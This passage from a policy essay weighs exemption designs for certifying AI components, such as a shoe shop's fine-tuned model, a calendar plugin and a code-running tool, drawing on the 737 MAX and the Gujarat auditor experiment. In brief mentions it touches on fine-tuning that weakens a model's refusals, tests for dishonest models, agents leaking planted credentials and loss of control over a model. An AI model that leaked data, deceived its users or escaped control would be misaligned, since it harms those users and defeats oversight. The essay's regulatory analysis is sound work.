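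Such a plan suits a device with one measurable task. A plan for the shoe shop's model would be harder to write, because the firm would need to specify acceptable results for honesty and refusals as well as for accuracy about returns. The plans are also too new for anyone to know whether manufacturers follow them faithfully over many years.

### Delegated certification of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The agency has long delegated part of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who check designs on the FAA's behalf. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

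Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, and wanted airlines' existing 737 pilots to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed maneuvers and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

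The FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know about this expansion when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function, which made the software hard for the FAA to evaluate. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

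In 2020, a House committee reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. The committee also published a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. The survey is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the studies of GRAS panels, because those studies covered who paid the experts but not whether the experts felt pressure.

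The FAA had far more control over the 737 MAX than the FDA has over a self-affirmed ingredient. It knew about the aircraft, could withhold the certificate, and had formally appointed the people who checked the design. The case is a warning about premarket review as well as self-certification, since a regulator can approve a dangerous product if it does not understand an important part. The FAA also responded badly to evidence of danger. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

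Delegation also has a respectable record. When the first MAX crashed, US passenger airlines had gone more than nine years without a major fatal accident, in aircraft that the FAA had largely certified through delegation. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers' employees also know the designs better than most officials could.

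Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The law also limits how much the FAA can delegate when a critical design feature is new. The FAA could have judged MCAS more easily if Boeing had clearly reported in 2016 that it had expanded what the system could do. The component exemption would not require makers to report such changes.

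## Designs for an AI component exemption

Under the component exemption as drafted earlier, a maker could choose its own experts, pay them and keep their opinion private. Nobody has tried this with AI components, so any judgment of its reliability has to rest partly on theory. Simple arithmetic and research on certifiers in other industries suggest which versions could work.

### Certifiers paid by their customers

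The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, although the rules are strict on paper. Auditors need technical degrees, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors can lose their certificates for filing false reports.

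*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen half of the plants and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

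Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of cases, often with readings just below the legal limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by 80 percent, to about 6 percent, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

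Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings. Auditors in the experiment received 45,000. A safety opinion on an AI component should arouse the same suspicion if its fee is lower than the cost of the tests it describes.

Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each. They argue that the changes depend on one another. With random assignment but no rechecks, an auditor could still take a bribe, and with rechecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

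How far this applies to AI depends on what the reviewer is checking. A second engineer who measures the same chimney ten days later can expect a similar reading, and a second reviewer can check a plugin's permissions at least as reliably. But two careful, honest reviewers of a fine-tuned model may ask different questions and reach different conclusions. Appointing reviewers independently gives them less reason to favor the maker but does not improve the tests they use.

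### Shopping for a favorable panel

A maker who dislikes one panel's opinion can ask another. As with food, nobody outside need ever hear about the refusal.

Suppose 5 percent of components are unsafe, close to the rates of serious faults that researchers have found in tool servers and agent skills. Suppose also that a panel clears 98 percent of safe components and 20 percent of unsafe ones. Both clearance rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them. If a maker can consult up to five panels and show only a favorable opinion, an unsafe component fails only when all five refuse it, so its chance of clearance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The table applies these figures to 10,000 components.

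| Rule | Unsafe components cleared, of 500 | Safe components cleared, of 9,500 | Unsafe share of those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 100 | 9,310 | 1.1% |
| Up to five panels, only a favorable opinion shown | 336 | 9,500 | 3.4% |
| Five panels, all opinions published, majority decides | 29 | 9,499 | 0.3% |

Getting five opinions instead of one can therefore make the result three times worse if the maker may hide unfavorable opinions, or more than three times better if it must disclose them all. Even an honest maker may have good reason to ask again. A single panel would refuse 590 components, of which 190 are safe, so a maker who thinks the panel has made a mistake will be right almost a third of the time.

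The model assumes that every refused maker keeps consulting new panels without changing the component, and that all panels are equally strict and make their mistakes independently. Some makers would fix the fault instead, in which case the private advice would have done some good. But if makers knew of a panel that cleared 60 percent of unsafe components, they could go straight to it, and the unsafe share would be 3.1 percent after a single consultation.

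Real panels would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the unsafe components have obvious faults, which a panel misses 5 percent of the time, and half have subtle ones, which it misses 35 percent of the time. The average miss rate is still 20 percent, but five private consultations would clear 56 percent of unsafe components instead of 67, and the unsafe share would be 2.8 percent. If all panels ran the same public test and always agreed, consulting more of them would leave the share at 1.1 percent, whether their opinions were hidden or published. AI panels probably would rely on many of the same tests, so the harm from hiding opinions and the benefit from publishing them would both be smaller than the table suggests.

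A rule against shopping for a favorable panel is easy to write. It would require the maker to register each panel before the panel began work, and the panel to publish its opinion whatever the result. Neither is possible if the whole process is secret.

### Four designs

The exemption could take at least four forms, which would treat the three example components quite differently.

| Design | Shoe-shop model | Calendar plugin | Code-running tool |
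|---|---|---|---|
| Secret self-affirmation | On sale once the firm is satisfied | On sale in any version its developer considers safe | On sale once its maker is satisfied |
| Public notice, with release allowed | On sale, with its test results open to criticism | On sale, with a new notice if it gains the power to send | On sale, with its sandbox open to inspection |
| Regulator's list of exempt uses | Needs full review | Display-only version exempt, sending version reviewed | Exempt only for spreadsheets in a locked sandbox |
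| Clearance by assigned reviewers | Waits for a reviewer, who may refuse for lack of a reliable test | Both versions wait, and the display-only one should pass easily | Waits, and probably passes only in a locked sandbox |

Secret self-affirmation prevents the failures that a maker notices and cares about, which is useful because most makers appear to be honest. It involves no fee or delay, but a small firm that takes the standard seriously must still pay for tests and perhaps a panel, while a careless competitor can just write a page saying its component is safe. After an incident, the regulator may not know that the component exists.

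Public notice would correct this with modest burden. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes something similar for frontier models. Developers would register a model before deployment, without needing a license, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Closely related models could share much of their paperwork. Companies that use a model would have to check that its developer had registered it. For components, an AI assistant could make that check automatically and block unregistered plugins. Food law has no comparable way to enforce notice, because food-making equipment cannot reject undeclared ingredients.

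McKernon and colleagues would keep much of their registry confidential, but a component notice would have to be public because outside experts are supposed to judge the evidence. It would list the version, the base model, the permissions, the tests and every panel the maker consulted. Software could fill in most of this, so a hobbyist might need an hour or two to complete the notice, though running the tests would take longer.

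The weakness of notice is that a component is already on sale before anyone reads its notice, and the notice may never be read. Random rechecks would discourage carelessness, because makers could not predict which components the examiners would choose. If makers filed 50,000 notices a year and each retest took one examiner a week, the regulator would need 20 examiners to retest 2 percent of the components, compared with 1,000 to review them all. But rechecks would usually find a dangerous component only after people had begun using it.

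The records must also date from the time of the tests, because a maker who writes the safety case after a complaint knows which results to leave out. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without such records and independent verification.

### A list of exempt uses

If the regulator published a list of exempt classes of uses, it and its advisers would decide once whether experts agree about each class, and the maker would only decide whether its component belonged to one. For example, an entry might cover calendar plugins that only display appointments, in assistants that keep appointment data from tools that could send it elsewhere. Software can check most of those conditions, so the maker would have little opportunity to judge its own component too favorably and no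 reason to look for a panel likely to approve it.

This would cost small makers almost nothing if their product fitted an entry. A product that fell just outside would need full review, which could push makers toward designs with fewer permissions. That would often be an improvement, but it could also deprive users of a useful feature with manageable risks.

A mistake on the list would affect every product in the class. The FDA, like the industry, wrongly believed partially hydrogenated oils were safe, and an AI regulator could make a similar mistake about sandboxes. Makers might also split one risky tool into two exempt parts, so each entry would need to limit the other components in the system as well as the one being sold.

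New plugins appear daily, so a list of products would soon be out of date. A list based on permissions should last longer, because most new plugins do familiar things such as reading files or sending messages. Makers could propose new entries, with the evidence published for comment.

The regulator would also need enough expertise to write the list. An early version of a California bill would have had a seven-member commission set standards for assessing AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped the commission, and the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to a state agency and requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.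 Similar groups could draft the list's entries for calendars, code-running tools or medical records.

Of the four designs, the list is the most promising for narrow tools because its reliability depends least on the maker's judgment. It cannot exempt the shoe shop's model, whose risks do not depend on permissions, because there is not yet enough evidence to list any class of fine-tuned models.

### Reviewers the maker does not choose

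The design closest to the Gujarat experiment would have a public body assign a reviewer to each component and pay the reviewer from a common fund. The maker could not release the component until the reviewer cleared it. This would prevent biased selection and panel shopping, including changing reviewers to avoid a difficult question, but it would not prevent errors that all reviewers share.

The cost of review depends on how many components are not exempt. If a list of exempt classes removed 80 percent of 50,000 components, reviewers would have 10,000 left. At one week each, these would require 200 full-time reviewers and, at $5,000 a week, cost $50 million a year. Charging each maker $5,000 would drive out many volunteers. A levy on the companies that sell access to base models could fund the reviews instead, since plugins and tools make their models more useful. Delays would still hurt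 small makers.

Randomly assigned reviewers also need the right expertise. An engineer who is excellent at finding flaws in a sandbox may know little about testing a fine-tuned model for dishonesty. The body could assign reviewers at random within each specialty, but in a specialty with five qualified people, the maker would soon know them all.

No current proposal would exempt AI components from safety review on the basis of self-certified expert consensus, though several would introduce outside reviewers for frontier models. Support for outside review has grown quickly, even among developers, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one developer's endorsement. The proposals differ mainly in who chooses and pays the reviewer.

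Under the FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives referred to committee in July 2026, the largest developers would choose their own verifier from those the government had licensed. To get a license, a verifier would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. It would send a report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one. But the developer could still hire the verifier with the most lenient reputation. This risk seems to be why the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers are really independent.

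Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described this as the only such requirement in an American AI law. California's new system is voluntary, and the state will set criteria for verifiers by 2028. A verifier may charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. This condition removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client.

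Two proposals address evaluators' funding more directly. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that a central body accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. According to the California committee, Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, and would let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer.

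The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using research centers that the government already funds as assessors for the classified federal test of cyber capabilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. The paper also objects that the director of the National Security Agency would both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. The same objection applies to a component regulator that both writes the list of exempt uses and judges whether it is working, so a separate office should probably do the rechecks. The Federation concedes that adding an assessor takes time and money.

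Critics doubt that there are enough competent reviewers. In a letter quoted by the California committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", lacking adequate standards and the resources for complex audits. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their concern about standards is reasonable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who supports California's approach, told CIO Dive that auditing works best against a defined set of expectations. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than auditors' methods.

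These criticisms apply most strongly to frontier models and fine-tuned ones like the shoe shop's, and much less to a plugin whose permissions a reviewer can read. Assigned reviewers would therefore be most reliable for components that a list could exempt anyway, and would do worst where judgment is most needed. But a reviewer who has no reliable test can still refuse clearance, which a maker certifying its own component without one seldom has a reason to do.

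### When a component or its base model changes

Any exemption would need a rule for when it ends. It would be better to end it when something the safety argument depends on changes, such as the tool's base model, than to require annual renewal. With annual renewal, a tool could stay exempt for months after its base model changed, and tools that had not changed would still need to be renewed.

If the base model changed, the display-only calendar plugin could keep its exemption, because the limit on its permissions holds whatever the model outputs. The assistant would still have to block the same flows of information. The code-running tool would need a fresh test of its sandbox with the new model. The shoe-shop firm would have to fine-tune again, and the result would be a new component.

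Retesting is a burden. A maker that supports four base models, each replaced three times a year, would face 12 rounds of tests annually. Base-model developers could reduce this burden by announcing replacements in advance and keeping the old version available for a month or two. A maker could also agree on the tests and pass marks beforehand, as medical device companies do with authorized change plans. Updates that only remove a permission or block an attack should take effect at once, with notice afterwards.

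Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must tell the government and the developer within seven days of deciding that new information or a change to the model has made its earlier finding invalid. A component reviewer could have the same duty.

A maker should be free to withdraw from a review, but should not be allowed to sell the same version for the same use afterwards. The reviewer's questions would stay on the public record and be passed to the next reviewer. These rules would not harm a maker that had abandoned the product, and a maker that had fixed the fault could submit a new version and explain the change.

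Products already in use are harder to deal with. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order suspending a model would normally extend to models fine-tuned from it, but the bill has no equivalent for a dangerous plugin. An assistant that checks a registry before loading a component could stop loading one whose exemption had ended, though this would not stop copies that run outside such assistants.

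### Liability and incident reports

Defenders of self-certification can plausibly argue that the threat of a lawsuit will make a large company careful without a regulator if harm from its product would be visible. The threat may do less to deter the developer of the calendar plugin, who may have few assets to lose and whose users may never trace a leak to the plugin.

Some proposals would reward certification with protection from liability. The early plan for California's system would have protected companies that volunteered for certification from certain kinds of liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Such protection would give small makers a reason to seek review, but it would be dangerous where makers choose their own verifiers, because it would also make a lenient verifier's certificate more valuable. California's final law is more cautious and treats an audit under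 the state's standards as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but the audit does not settle the case. A court can thus give a careful maker some credit without having to accept a bad audit.

Under the FRONTIER Act, people could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations might agree to be verifiers. But the bill leaves losing the license as the main penalty for carelessness. The government would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had assessed proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

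The bill would also require frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Such incidents include the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. A plugin that leaked one company's calendars would not qualify. A component rule would need a lower threshold, and the duty to report should fall mainly on the company that runs the assistant, because it holds the logs. The plugin's developer would only have to pass on complaints.

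Since many leaks would go unreported, the regulator could look for them itself by planting fake passwords in test accounts, as researchers have done with agents, and checking where they turn up. That would be the closest AI equivalent to the unannounced visits in Gujarat.

### Is any exposure low enough to ignore?

Food law can exempt some packaging chemicals because people consume so little of them. A similar exemption for AI components would save small makers a lot of work, but it is not obvious what to measure in place of consumption.

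Computing power is the usual basis for a threshold. Salvador's *Certified Safe* lists the concern that a computing threshold may be inadequate among the main challenges for approving frontier models. Such a threshold would work even worse for components. The FRONTIER Act adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so whether a fine-tuned model exceeds the threshold depends almost entirely on its base model. As with the European threshold, the total would not reflect how much fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals.

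The number of users is closer to exposure in the ordinary sense. Suppose a plugin leaks private information once in every 100,000 uses, and each user uses it 1,000 times a year. It will leak about once a year with 100 users and about 10,000 times with a million, but each user faces the same 1 percent annual risk either way. A cap on users would therefore limit the total damage without reducing each user's risk, whereas the food threshold protects each person however many others eat the product. Even one user of the code-running tool could be enough for an attack on thousands of strangers.

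A cap on users could still be useful for trials. The regulator might let a maker offer a low-stakes component to up to 1,000 people while the component awaited review, provided that the maker hosted it and could count its users. A cap would be a poor permanent exemption. Nearly all models on Hugging Face have 100 downloads or fewer, so even a threshold of 100 would exempt them, probably including many "uncensored" ones.

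The best counterpart is a limit on what a component can reach. A tool that can read only public information and cannot change or send anything poses little risk to its user beyond wrong answers. A regulator could exempt such tools without estimating doses or counting users. As with other entries on the list, the limit would have to cover everything connected to the tool.
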